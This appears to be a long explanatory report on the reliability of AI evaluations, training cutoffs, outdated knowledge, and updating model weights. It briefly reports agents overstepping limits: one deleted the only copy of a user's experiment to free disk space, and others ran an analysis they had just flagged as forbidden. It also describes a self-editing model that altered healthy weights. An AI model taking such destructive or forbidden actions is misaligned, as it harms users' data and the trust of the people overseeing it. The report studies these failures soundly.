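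More runs reduce only one kind of uncertainty. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, treat the tasks in a test as a random selection from a larger population. With M tasks and N runs of each, the variance of the average score is

(τ² + v/N) / M

where τ² is the variance of the success probability between tasks and v is the average variance from run to run within a task. Only v shrinks with more runs.

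When the erratic and predictable agents each run 100 tasks once, both scores have a standard error of 4 points as estimates of performance on similar tasks. For the erratic agent, v is 0.16 and τ² is zero, so running each task eight times reduces the standard error to 1.4 points. For the predictable agent, v is zero and τ² is 0.16, so the standard error stays at 4 points however many times each task is run, and only adding tasks reduces it. Milletarì and Kundu warn that even with more tasks, a test full of unrepresentative ones will give a precise estimate of performance on the wrong kind of work.

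A large gap on a single-run leaderboard is still good evidence that one model did better on those tasks with that harness, but it doesn't show which successes would happen again. Sediqin and colleagues examined 180 passes by five models on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and found that 68 of those tasks failed in at least one of the five runs. Recorded passes are a favourable selection because a task that an agent solves half the time enters the list only when the recorded run happens to succeed. Some recorded failures would likewise succeed on a second attempt, so the average score can be about right even when many individual results are not repeatable.

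### Rare behaviour among millions of uses

Some behaviours are so rare that they are unlikely to appear even in a large test. Suppose an agent deletes a user's files once in 100,000 tasks. A test with 1,000 runs has about a 1 percent chance of including a deletion. In a service that handles a million tasks a day, the same agent would delete files about ten times a day.

If a behaviour appears in none of n independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95 percent confidence). After 1,000 clean runs, that limit is 0.3 percent, or 3,000 cases in a million uses. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million clean runs, and those runs would have to resemble real use. Users bring odd files, unclear requests and unusual software that a test may not include.

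Ordinary scores can also hide harm that occurred during a test. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their collection of runs, three quarters of them irreversible. In one run, an agent that needed disk space deleted the only copy of a long experiment, but the test still counted the task as solved. A search for suspicious keywords missed 77 percent of the unsafe actions, so finding them required reading the runs in full.

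Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 percent would still have a good average. They recommend treating safety as a separate condition that an agent must meet, as aviation regulators do when they set a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

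### Why copies of a model share mistakes

If answers vary, a natural remedy is to ask several times and take the majority. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gives the right one with probability 0.6. With five independent votes, the majority is right when at least three are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

If the model is right with probability 0.4, the same calculation gives 0.32. Voting strengthens whichever answer the model gives most often, so it helps when that answer is right and hurts when it is wrong. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, the score would stay at 50 percent.

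Copies of one model have the same weights, so given the same prompt they assign the same probability to each answer, whatever seed each uses. If a misunderstanding learned in training makes a wrong answer the most likely one, a vote among a thousand copies will choose it more reliably than a vote among five. Copies may therefore agree only because they all make the same mistake.

Statisticians describe the loss with an effective number of votes,

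N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the voters' errors. At a correlation of 0.3, eight votes are worth only 2.6 independent ones, as *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) calculates, and no number of voters is worth more than 3.3. The paper also reports an attempt to make copies of a model more independent in a mathematics competition by giving each a different strategy, such as starting with small cases or working backwards. It did not work. A theorem in *Odds Law* (2026) makes the limit more precise. As the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that something the voters share makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right.

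Using different models gives limited help because they often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this tends to happen with models that share a developer or basic design, and with models that are individually accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent and at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. Giving weaker models an equal vote probably also lowered the majority's score.

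A good checker can find a correct answer that a majority vote among runs would reject. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, to judge whether a run had gone wrong. When Scout picked the best of five runs on each Terminal-Bench task, the success rate rose from 81.8 to 90.2 percent. But on some tasks every run fails, which leaves the checker no correct answer to choose.

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models 97 problems in industrial quality control, with three attempts at each. Depending on the model, 23 to 37 percent of the problems were solved at least once, and the other 63 to 77 percent were failed every time. The problems must have differed in how likely a model was to solve them. If every problem had the same chance of success, a model that solved 37 percent at least once would solve only about 0.3 percent all three times, but the models solved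 between 10 and 29 percent all three times.

One failure recurred across 18 tasks in which a check showed that a manufacturing process was unstable. Under the quality standard, instability invalidates the usual calculation of how well the process meets its specifications, so the agent should take a different route. The agents did the calculation anyway in 216 of 234 first attempts. Only two of the 13 models solved any of these tasks on all three attempts. Across the whole test, Peng and colleagues found 174 cases in which an agent recorded the correct warning and then ran the forbidden analysis.

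The scoring was strict, since running the analysis counted as an error even if the final report ignored the result. Experts who read a sample of the reports estimated that agents acted on invalid evidence in 47 percent of the situations that called for stopping or changing course. Some models made better decisions in those situations when told that stopping was an acceptable way to finish. GPT-6 Astra's share of correct decisions rose from 23 to 79 percent. But when it should have continued, Astra stopped or went astray more often, and its share of correct decisions fell from 82 to 67 percent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not improve.

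## What a fixed training cutoff leaves a model believing

Asking a model the same question many times won't correct an answer that has become outdated since training. If the training text ends in June and a company replaces its chief executive in August, the model is likely to give the old name in every run. But the cutoff is less definite than it sounds, and many outdated answers concern changes that happened well before it.

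### Cutoffs and release dates

OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's knowledge cutoff as 30 April 2026, and AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* dates its launch on Amazon's cloud service to 8 September. Anthropic's *Models overview*, *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1* give the cutoffs for the Claude models. The last two also give exact release dates, and Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) gives the release months of the 5.5 models.

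| Model | Stated cutoff | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 8 September 2026 (on Amazon's service) |

These models were therefore between two and five months out of date when they became available. Anthropic has committed to keeping Fable 5 available until at least 9 June 2027, when the model's newest training text will be more than 16 months old. A newer model doesn't always have newer knowledge. Claude Fable 5.2 has the same June 2026 cutoff as its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

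A model's training text can also extend past the period for which its knowledge is reliable, and a single cutoff date doesn't show this. In May 2026, Anthropic's models page gave two dates for each model. The "training data cutoff" marks the end of the text used, and the "reliable knowledge cutoff" is the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". These were January 2026 and August 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and July 2025 and February 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Both dates are the same for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

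It is easy to confuse a model's reliable date with the end of its training data. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, a help page for users, lists August 2025 as the reliable date for Sonnet 4.6 and July 2025 as the end of training data for Haiku 4.5. Comparing those two dates makes the models look one month apart, but Sonnet is six months ahead on both measures.

Some training text may even come from after the stated cutoff. Anthropic puts the cutoff of Claude Opus 5 at May 2026, but according to Anthropic's (2026) summary of the model's training data, web crawling continued until July 2026. A model trained this way could reproduce a few facts about June and July but miss most of what happened in those months.

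### Why the last months are thin

People keep writing about an event for years. When a developer finishes collecting text, an election from five years ago has appeared in news reports, encyclopedia entries, books and many passing mentions, while last month's election has only early coverage. Old pages also stay on the web, and people rarely correct them.

Suppose 1,000 web pages a year name a city's mayor. One mayor serves for eight years, and a successor takes office three months before the cutoff. The training text then contains about 8,000 pages with the old name and 250 with the new one. Many of these pages give no date near the name, such as a page that mentions the mayor opening a library. The model can therefore still be more likely to answer with the old name, even though its training text includes the election result.

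A method by Cheng and colleagues estimates a model's cutoff from how well the model predicts documents of different dates. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) lists the method's estimates for 13 open models. All 13 were too early, by 2.7 years on average. For OLMo2-7B, whose training text runs to December 2023, the estimate was September 2018. Van Adrichem's team treats these gaps as errors in the method, but one would also expect them if older text dominates the training data.

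### Why a model cannot tell what year it is

Because its weights stay fixed, a model cannot determine from its own computation how long ago its training ended, and can at best estimate it. If people use a model evenly from September 2026 to September 2027, and its training text ends in June 2026, the average call comes about nine months after the cutoff. A model that answers as if no time has passed since training will therefore usually place the current date too early.

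Van Adrichem and colleagues used two methods to measure what year models assume it is. In the indirect one, they gave a model the words "In 1960 there" and compared the probability of a past-tense verb ("was", "were") with that of a present or future one ("is", "are", "will"). They repeated this for each year from 1950 to 2050 and took the first year for which the past tense was less likely than the present or future. Across the same 13 models, before any post-training, this year differed from the real cutoff by only about ten months on average.

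The other way was to ask for the current year in ten different wordings. Before post-training, the small model OLMo2-1B gave answers that averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns from example conversations, OLMo2-1B answered 2023 every time.

To find out where that answer came from, the researchers changed the examples. When they removed every example containing a number of 1,000 or more, the model settled on 2021. When they added 200 to every year in the examples, it answered 2223. Learning to follow instructions thus made the model's answers consistent, and the years in the examples determined which year it gave.

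Putting the date in the system prompt works well for direct questions. A version of OLMo2-1B trained with a year in its system prompt repeated that year in 94.6 percent of 351 tests, one for each year from 1900 to 2250. But the year implied by the verb test matched the prompted year in only 1.7 percent of cases and always fell between 2019 and 2030. Three larger Qwen3.5 models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion weights, always gave the prompted year when asked, but the year implied by the verb test matched it in 0.6, 1.1 and 53.3 percent of cases.

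Verb tense in a short fragment is a narrow test, and the study did not check whether the mismatch causes mistakes in ordinary answers. The mismatch could cause them when nothing in a question draws attention to the date. For example, a model might correctly give the year as 2026 and then describe a conference planned for 2025 as upcoming. The effects are more obvious when the input contains no date, as the model may then get people's ages wrong or deny that recent events have happened.

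### Old holders, recent holders and invented names

*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) sorts wrong answers by comparing them with the dated history of a fact. Suppose A held an office until 2020, B held it until 2023, and C then took over. In 2026, someone asks a model with a 2022 cutoff who holds the office.

If the model names B, its answer was correct at its cutoff, and Elbadry and colleagues call it "obsolete-current". If it names A, who had left office two years before the cutoff, they call the answer "stale recall". If it names D, who never held the office, they call the answer a confabulation. If a model with a 2024 cutoff names A or B, they count the answer as an anachronism, because C was already in office by then.

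Their examples from Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose training cutoff is September 2022, include real cases of each. Asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, it named Wolf, who was governor at the cutoff, instead of Shapiro. Asked who coaches the football club PSG in 2026, it named Tuchel, who had left before the cutoff. The confabulation label is less certain than the others, because a name may be missing from the record only because the record is incomplete.

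Only the obsolete-current answer follows directly from the cutoff, since even careful training could not have taught the model about C in 2022. In stale recall, the model gave A even though B had been in office for two years when the training text ended. A later cutoff would not necessarily fix that error.

A model's confidence gives little indication of whether a fact has changed since its training cutoff. One study tested whether common measures of uncertainty could separate changed facts from unchanged ones, using six models with up to 9 billion weights and 3,511 questions about heads of government, coaches, company chairs and owners. Each measure was scored on the probability that it ranked a changed fact as more uncertain than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. The existing measures averaged between 0.49 and 0.56. When models recalled outdated facts, nearly a third of those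 answers had lower measured uncertainty than the median correct answer.

This is less odd than it looks. Uncertainty reflects how consistently the training text supports an answer, and text from before 2023 may support B without any disagreement. A simple calculation with no access to the model did better. It estimates the chance that a fact has changed as

1 − e^(−ρt)

where ρ is the number of changes per year before the cutoff and t is the number of years since. For a coaching job that changes hands once a year, the estimate two years after the cutoff is 1 − e^(−2), or 86 percent. For an office that changes every five years, it is 33 percent. This scored 0.71 on facts that had changed at least once before the cutoff.

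Elbadry and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the numbers inside each model, and it scored between 0.80 and 0.93. The weights cannot contain the later events, so the classifier must be using something else, perhaps how often an office changes hands or how many competing names the model has for it. On the questions where both methods applied, the classifier scored 0.905 and the simple calculation scored 0.709, so past rates of change do not fully explain the classifier's performance.

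### Medical guidelines

Medical societies revise their guidelines as new evidence arrives, so a treatment in a 2018 guideline may be gone by 2024. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a test called TempoMed-Bench from such revisions. They used language models to find successive guidelines by the same organisation on the same topic and to extract points where two versions conflicted.

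This produced 721 multiple-choice questions. Each has one option from the newer guideline, one from the older, two plausible options that match neither, and "I don't know". The team asked every question with the options in three different orders.

| Share of answers (percent) | Newer guideline | Older guideline | Neither | "I don't know" | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7 | 15.1 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 8.9 |
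| GPT-4.1 | 71.1 | 16.9 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4o | 45.0 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 36.7 | 9.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9 | 25.3 | 14.0 | 5.6 | 0.2 |

When GPT-5 chose a wrong recommendation, it chose the outdated one 84 percent of the time, compared with about a third if its errors were random. These mistakes are hard to spot because the advice was once official and a search can turn up a respectable source for it. GPT-4o gave fewer outdated answers mainly because it declined to answer so often. When it did pick a recommendation, it chose the current one 83 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for GPT-5.

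Accuracy fell gradually as the newer guidelines became more recent, with no sudden drop at the cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that established guidelines are cited more and so appear more often in training text. The multiple-choice format may also make the decline more gradual, because a model can sometimes guess which of two treatments is newer.

The models did far worse on questions about the past. When a question named the year of the older guideline, they got only 25 to 54 percent as many right as when it was about the newer one. In a separate test, models were given a statement from each of two successive guidelines and had to say, for every year from 2000 to 2026, whether they agreed with it. GPT-5 switched from the old statement to the new one at about the right year in 3.6 percent of cases, and in 78 percent its answers followed no recognisable pattern. This is a demanding standard,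 because each case takes 54 answers. Even if each answer had an independent 98 percent chance of being right, only about a third of cases would have no errors. Still, the results suggest that models often have a preferred answer to a medical question without a reliable record of when it applied.

Search tools did not consistently help the models. Guan and colleagues connected GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 to ToolUniverse and Biomni, which let models search medical literature. On questions about the newer guideline, GPT-5's score rose from 79.7 percent to 85.3 with ToolUniverse but fell to 76.6 with Biomni. GPT-4.1's score changed by about one point either way. The starting scores are higher than in the main test, so the two sets of results are not comparable. The largest gain was on the historical questions, where ToolUniverse raised GPT-5's score from 37.7 to 51.9 percent.

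In one failure the researchers examined, the system had found the right guideline, but a general web search had also added documents that conflicted with it, and the model chose the wrong answer. A model with access to current text still has to work out which of several texts is current. These were off-the-shelf tools, however, and better search methods may help more.

### Code for an interface that has changed

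Programmers meet the same problem when they ask a model to write code that uses another company's software. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists changes that stop existing programs from working with the new model. For example, programs can no longer switch off the model's thinking text, and a request that tries to do so gets an error. Opus 5.5 has a June 2026 cutoff and came out in September, so even code that it writes from memory to call itself might fail.

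A programmer or agent can at least use an error message to work out what to fix, but another change on the list causes no error. Text that the model writes between tool calls now comes back empty unless the program requests it, so an app that displayed this text as progress updates would stop showing them. An agent that tests its code only for error messages would miss this. These examples show how outdated code can fail, but not how often models write it.

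### What models claim to know about financial history

People often try to find out where a model's knowledge ends by asking it. Knowing the cutoff matters in finance, where researchers test forecasting methods on past periods (backtesting). If a model's training data includes what a share price did next, a good score is not evidence that the model can forecast.

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared claimed knowledge with tested knowledge on 2,226 US facts from 1999 to 2026. The facts were monthly economic figures such as inflation, month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. In one task, the model chose the right value from four nearby ones, or from three outcomes for a rate decision. In another, each value appeared twice, once with the words "I know this value" and once as a guess by a model that does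 not know.

To avoid counting easy guesses as knowledge, the researchers excluded from the knowledge score the 47 percent of numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. They also gave increases, decreases and unchanged rates equal weight, because the Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78 percent of months. That left 1,340 facts, with a chance score of about 27 percent.

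| Percent | Correct | Claimed to know | Correct when claiming to know | Correct when denying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76 | 38 | 95 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54 | 28 | 65 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 20 | 83 | 34 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43 | 48 | 58 | 29 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 71 | 38 | 31 |

The accuracy in the first column covers only the 1,340 facts, while the claims in the second cover all 2,226. Other figures in the paper imply that GPT-5 claimed to know about 45 percent of those 1,340, so the gap is smaller than 76 against 38, but still large.

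GPT-5's denials may have been accurate. Someone with a 61 percent chance of being right could fairly call the answer a guess, and recognising a share price among four options is easier than recalling it to the cent. The gap was widest for share prices, with 59 percent correct and only 5 percent claimed. But a vague memory that lifts accuracy from 27 to 61 percent is enough to spoil a backtest, whether or not the model reports knowing the answer.

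The small Qwen model had the opposite problem, claiming to know most of the facts while scoring not far above chance. Llama-3.3-70B had both problems, depending on the date. Its accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it continued to claim knowledge until the first quarter of 2023, so its claims were almost useless for nearly two years' worth of facts. Its developer, Meta, gives December 2023 as the cutoff. GPT-5's accuracy and claims of knowledge both ended in the third quarter of 2024, in line with its stated cutoff of September.

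These boundaries depend on the kind of fact and on how the researchers define the end of a model's knowledge. With a different threshold, GPT-4o's gap grew from one quarter to six, while Llama's stayed at six or seven. Monthly financial figures are also more obscure than, say, the winner of a presidential election, so the same models may well know about better-known events from later dates.

### When a model cannot ignore what happened later

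Backtesters also try telling the model to answer as if the date were earlier. Qian and colleagues tested this by adding instructions such as "Assume that today is May 31, 2023" to prediction requests. The share of GPT-5's answers that included a claim of already knowing the outcome fell from 39 percent to 1 percent, while its accuracy hardly changed, from 76 to 75 percent.

GPT-5 was asked to predict Intel's closing share price for January 2021 as if it were December 31, 2020. It said that it did not know the outcome and chose $55.51, which was the actual price. On facts from before its measured knowledge cutoff, 82 percent of the answers it labelled as predictions were correct. On later facts, its accuracy was 39 percent. A researcher who tested only the earlier period would mistake the model's memory for forecasting skill.

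Throwing out the facts that a model claims to know doesn't solve the problem. For GPT-5, this left 46 percent of the facts from before its boundary, and the model still gave the right value for 75 percent of those, compared with 33 percent after the boundary. Another option is to use models trained only on text from before a chosen date. Those tested by Qian and colleagues have 1 to 1.5 billion weights and scored close to chance on facts from both before and after their cutoffs, so they are too weak to serve as a comparison. For large models, it is safer to test on events after the point where measured knowledge ends.

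Leakage is hardest to prevent when the question doesn't mention the later event. Suppose a model has to answer as if it were December 2019, and someone asks when the Tokyo Olympics will take place. The right answer is 2020, but the model can easily give 2021 because it has learned that the Games were postponed during the pandemic.

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tried to improve results on such questions with two short additions to the prompt. The first has the model restate its pretend cutoff in a sentence before it answers. The second has it write a sentence of relevant facts with their years, using only what was available by that date. With both additions, in that order, scores on questions about indirect effects of later events rose from 50.5 to 66.4 percent for GPT-4o, from 39.0 to 58.6 percent for Llama-3.3-70B, and from 61.6 to 70.2 percent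 for the open model gpt-oss-120b.

Asking for ordinary step-by-step reasoning could lower scores sharply, and it cut GPT-4o's score on the same questions to 25.1 percent. Asai and colleagues think longer reasoning brings up relevant events from after the pretend cutoff, which then influence the answer.

Another test used 900 historical events, 100 from each century since the thirteenth. The pretend cutoff ranged from the year of the event to nine years earlier, and the model had to say whether an event of that name had ever occurred. With a plain instruction, Llama-3.3-70B gave the required "no" in 72.0 percent of cases on average, although it could date every event correctly when it had no pretend cutoff. The rate was 74.9 percent when the cutoff was nine years before the event and 67.3 percent when it was in the same year. Adding both sentences raised the average to 89.5 percent.

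Because "no" was the right answer in every scored case, a prompt that just made the model more likely to answer "no" would also have improved the result. A fairer test would include events from before the pretend cutoff, for which the correct answer is "yes". The questions about indirect effects are better evidence, because a model has to pick the correct outcome from several options. On those questions, even the best combination of the two sentences left 29 to 41 percent of answers wrong.

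## Bringing a trained model up to date: search and changes to the weights

A developer can give a trained model newer information by adding current search results to its input, or by changing its weights through further training or direct edits. Many assistants already search the web, but changing the weights of a model in service is still mostly a research topic.

### Where a search can fail

Suppose a model's training text ends in June, a football club replaces its coach in September, and a user asks in December who coaches the club. The model has to request a search instead of answering from memory. It then has to write a query that finds recent pages, choose a page that is up to date, and use the name on that page rather than the one it learned. If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four succeed about 81 percent of the time (0.95^4 ≈ 0.81).

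Failing to search does the most harm because the model then never sees the newer information. This is most likely when the old answer seems certain. Suppose the training text makes the model 98 percent sure of who the club's coach was in June. If the club changes coach about once a year, the chance of a change in the next six months is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39 percent, so the model's answer has only about a 60 percent chance of being right in December (0.98 × 0.61). A model that searches only when its confidence is below 90 percent would skip the search. Real models probably have this problem, since Elbadry and colleagues found that the usual measures of uncertainty hardly separate changed facts from unchanged ones.

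A harness can instead search based on the type of question, always doing so when someone asks about office-holders, prices or software versions. Some of these searches are unnecessary, and the rule misses requests that depend on a changing fact without asking about it, such as a request to draft a letter to the mayor.

A model can write its outdated belief into the search query. A search for the old coach's name and "tactics this season" will mostly find pages about the old coach. Models also often misjudge what year it is, and a query that includes the wrong year will find pages from that year.

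Choosing among search results is hard because an old article that many sites link to can rank above a recent notice, and many pages have no date. In the medical tests by Guan and colleagues, one set of search tools improved GPT-5's answers about current guidelines and another made them worse.

### When the page and the weights disagree

Suppose a page naming a new coach is 50 times as likely to turn up if the club has changed coach as if it hasn't. Someone who starts with a 39 percent chance of a change should then be 97 percent sure, because the odds are 0.39/0.61 × 50, or about 32 to 1. But someone who treats the June knowledge as current starts at 2 percent and ends at only 51 percent. Language models don't explicitly do this calculation, but it shows how ignoring the time since training makes good evidence look weak.

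A model that always relied on the page would make the opposite mistake and repeat hoaxes and rumours. It should usually rely on its training for settled matters, such as the boiling point of water, and on a good recent page for facts such as who holds a job when the holder changes often.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar conflict. Agents answered 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose tables and formats changed halfway through. Leading models often held on to early, incorrect beliefs even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. Those beliefs came from earlier text in the same task, so this is only indirect evidence about knowledge in the weights.

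Checking every answer avoids relying on the model's own certainty. *Route to Remember* (2026) describes a system that stores facts about a user in a model's weights and compares each answer the model gives from them with a text store. The model did well on recent material, but it lost facts as they aged and could not detect when a fact had never been recorded. The check helps only if someone keeps the text store current.

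Even a successful search has to be repeated for the next user who asks about the coach.

### Why developers do not simply keep training

New training can destroy old abilities, as a toy model with two weights shows. The model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 1. In the old task, the input is (1, 1) and the model correctly outputs 2. In a new task, the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is 3. Training on the new task alone raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1, because x₂ is 0. The model now solves the new task but outputs 4 on the old one.

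Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks. Training did not find them because no example in the new data required the old answer. Developers can mix old examples into the new training data, but no collection of examples covers all of a large model's abilities. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) reports that repeated training on new instructions has eroded models' subject knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. Even a successful edit to one fact can weaken unrelated abilities.

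Each change to the weights also requires new tests and approvals, so a developer who updated a model every night would have to repeat them every day.

Training on users' conversations adds other risks. A model that serves every customer could learn one customer's text and repeat it to another. Information in the weights is much harder to trace, expire or delete than a stored note, because it is spread across many numbers. Someone could also use many accounts to repeat a false claim until the model learned it. Even without an attacker, training can turn a passing remark or the model's own mistake into lasting behaviour.

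### What belongs in the weights

The survey *Learning to Remember* (2026) uses the term parametric memory for information held in a model's internal states, weights or added modules. This includes the cached numbers that attention uses, although these usually last only for a session. Edited weights and added modules can last across sessions and make answering efficient, but they are often less transparent than stored text and harder to edit safely.

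Developers can write information into a model without retraining all of it. Methods such as ROME and MEMIT change the weights associated with a particular fact. Developers can also add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside the original ones and can be removed later. According to *DPPM* (2026), newer systems such as Doc-to-LoRA can generate an adapter from a text in a single pass, without a separate round of training for each text. Giving each user a separate adapter would keep one user's information out of the weights that others use.

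Restricting changes to one part of a model protects its other abilities, but it can also limit learning. *Delta N-gram* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers wrote new information only into a lookup table inside a model. This disturbed the model's responses to general inputs less than the other methods they compared, but the model learned weakly and the stored tasks interfered with one another.

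*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes weights as an attractive place to store knowledge that is stable, often used and well checked. By that standard, a company's long-established coding conventions might go into an adapter, while the name of a football team's coach should stay in text.

### Google's sleep framework

In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented a method for storing what a model reads in its weights. The underlying paper, *Language Models Need Sleep*, describes a model that alternates between a wake phase, in which it processes input, and a sleep phase, in which it receives little or no new input and trains on text it generates itself.

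The method groups some of the weights into blocks that update at different rates. One block might update every 1,000 steps and the next every 10,000. Each update to the faster block can erase something it had learned, so the system first copies that knowledge to the slower block.

To do this, the system calculates the fast block's new weights but doesn't apply them yet. It then sets up a "student", a copy of the model with the new fast weights and a few extra weights in the slower block. The unchanged model is the "teacher". Training adjusts only the extra weights to bring the student's token probabilities close to the teacher's. It also rewards the student for continuing the teacher's texts in a similar way. The system then applies the update to the fast block, and the extra weights preserve what the update would have erased.

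All the other weights stay frozen during this copying, which protects the older knowledge in them. But the model must either grow over time or start with a reserve of unused weights, which can run out. *Language Models Need Sleep* attributes forgetting to limited capacity, but the toy model above had enough capacity for both tasks and still forgot one. Training the student to match the teacher addresses this other kind of forgetting, because it makes the old behaviour part of the new training objective.

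In the other stage of sleep, called dreaming, the model generates practice texts from new material. The system selects the most promising texts and a few random ones, trains a separate copy of the model on each, and rewards the model for texts that improve the copy's score on a task. Someone still has to supply the task and a way to score it, although the paper says that dreaming needs no human supervision.

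In one experiment, models learned from short passages and then answered questions without seeing the passages again. The comparison included SEAL, an earlier method in which a model also writes its own training texts.

| Correct answers (percent) | After one passage | After 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |
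| Full sleep method | 48.9 | 46.2 |

Dreaming accounts for most of the gain, and the improvement over SEAL is only two to three points. Even with the full method, the model got more than half the questions wrong, so the method is not yet a dependable way to store facts.

The results on forgetting are more encouraging. A model was given material on two languages it had not seen in training, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. When the material was only in its context window, its translations were much worse than when it learned each language separately. With three consolidation stages, it nearly matched the scores from learning them separately. Sleep also raised Qwen3-8B's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 73.8 to 79.2 percent, but on the 2025 competition only from 68.1 to 69.0 percent.

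These experiments used small models, such as versions of Llama and Qwen with 1 to 8 billion weights. Keeping two languages apart is also much easier than learning from months of conversations with millions of users, some of whom are wrong or malicious.

### A model that edits its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to its own weights and its graded answers to practice maths problems. The model could write code to change a copy of its weights, then run the copy to see whether it did better. The software blocked ordinary training, so the model had to choose each change by reasoning.

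In the main experiment, the model had eight sessions, each starting from the original weights. Before the model submitted an edit, the software tested it on problems the model could not otherwise use. The model withdrew in five sessions and submitted an edit in three. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. The model answered each problem eight times, so this gain is very unlikely to be due to chance.

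The edit added 0.5 to one setting in every linear-attention layer, where this setting affects how quickly information from earlier text fades. Afterwards, fewer answers ran out of tokens before they were complete. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times and never answered. The edit therefore seems to have reduced this kind of repetition more than it added mathematical knowledge, and it gave the model no information from after its training cutoff. A harness that detected such loops and restarted the answer might recover some of the same points.

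Smaller models from the same family did badly. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit. The 4-billion-weight model broke its copy with every edit and withdrew them all at the end. The 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5 percent to zero. It had tested the edit only on problems it was already getting wrong, so its tests could not show a drop in accuracy.

Fan and colleagues also damaged a copy of the 27-billion-weight model by replacing part of one matrix with random numbers, and the copy then solved none of the test problems. The undamaged model, told only that some values were corrupt, found the damaged matrix and capped its extreme values. The copy's accuracy recovered to 33.0 percent, compared with 58.5 percent for the original. Changing that matrix alone would have brought accuracy to 55.0 percent, but the model also changed 19 healthy matrices, which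 lowered accuracy by 22 points.

A model can therefore diagnose a fault correctly and still do harm while repairing it. Fan and colleagues recommend that people evaluate both the safety and the task performance of every version that a model makes of itself, and confirm the version before anyone uses it.

### Measuring whether a system learns from experience

A capable system may do well on a series of tasks without learning anything from them. To separate learning from existing ability, Asawa and colleagues ran each system twice, once with its earlier experience and once with a fresh start on every problem. They define the normalised gain as

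(score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 without experience and 55 with it, out of a possible 100, has a gain of 15/60, or 25 percent.

The tests cover six fields, including software engineering, disease forecasting and poker. Each contains a hidden pattern that a system can learn only by working through the problems. The simplest system kept the full history in the context window. Others kept a notepad, retrieved selected memories (Mem0) or maintained a list of lessons (ACE).

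| System | Model | Gain (percent) | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 | $38.60 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 | $31.50 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 | $18.30 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | $18.40 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history outperforms systems built to manage memory. The results for the notepads and ACE support this, but Mem0 matched the full history on gain with the same model. The margins of error are several points wide, so the ranking of the top systems is uncertain. A full history also works only while it fits in the context window, and these tests involved only tens of problems in a row.

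In most tasks, the environment changed partway through, as in the database example. The gain on the first problem after a change measures how well old lessons carry over (stability), and the gain on later problems measures how well the system learns new ones (plasticity). With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the notepad kept old lessons best but adapted less well, while the full history and Claude Code adapted quickly. ACE showed almost no stability, and the same was true of GPT-5.4 with its full history.

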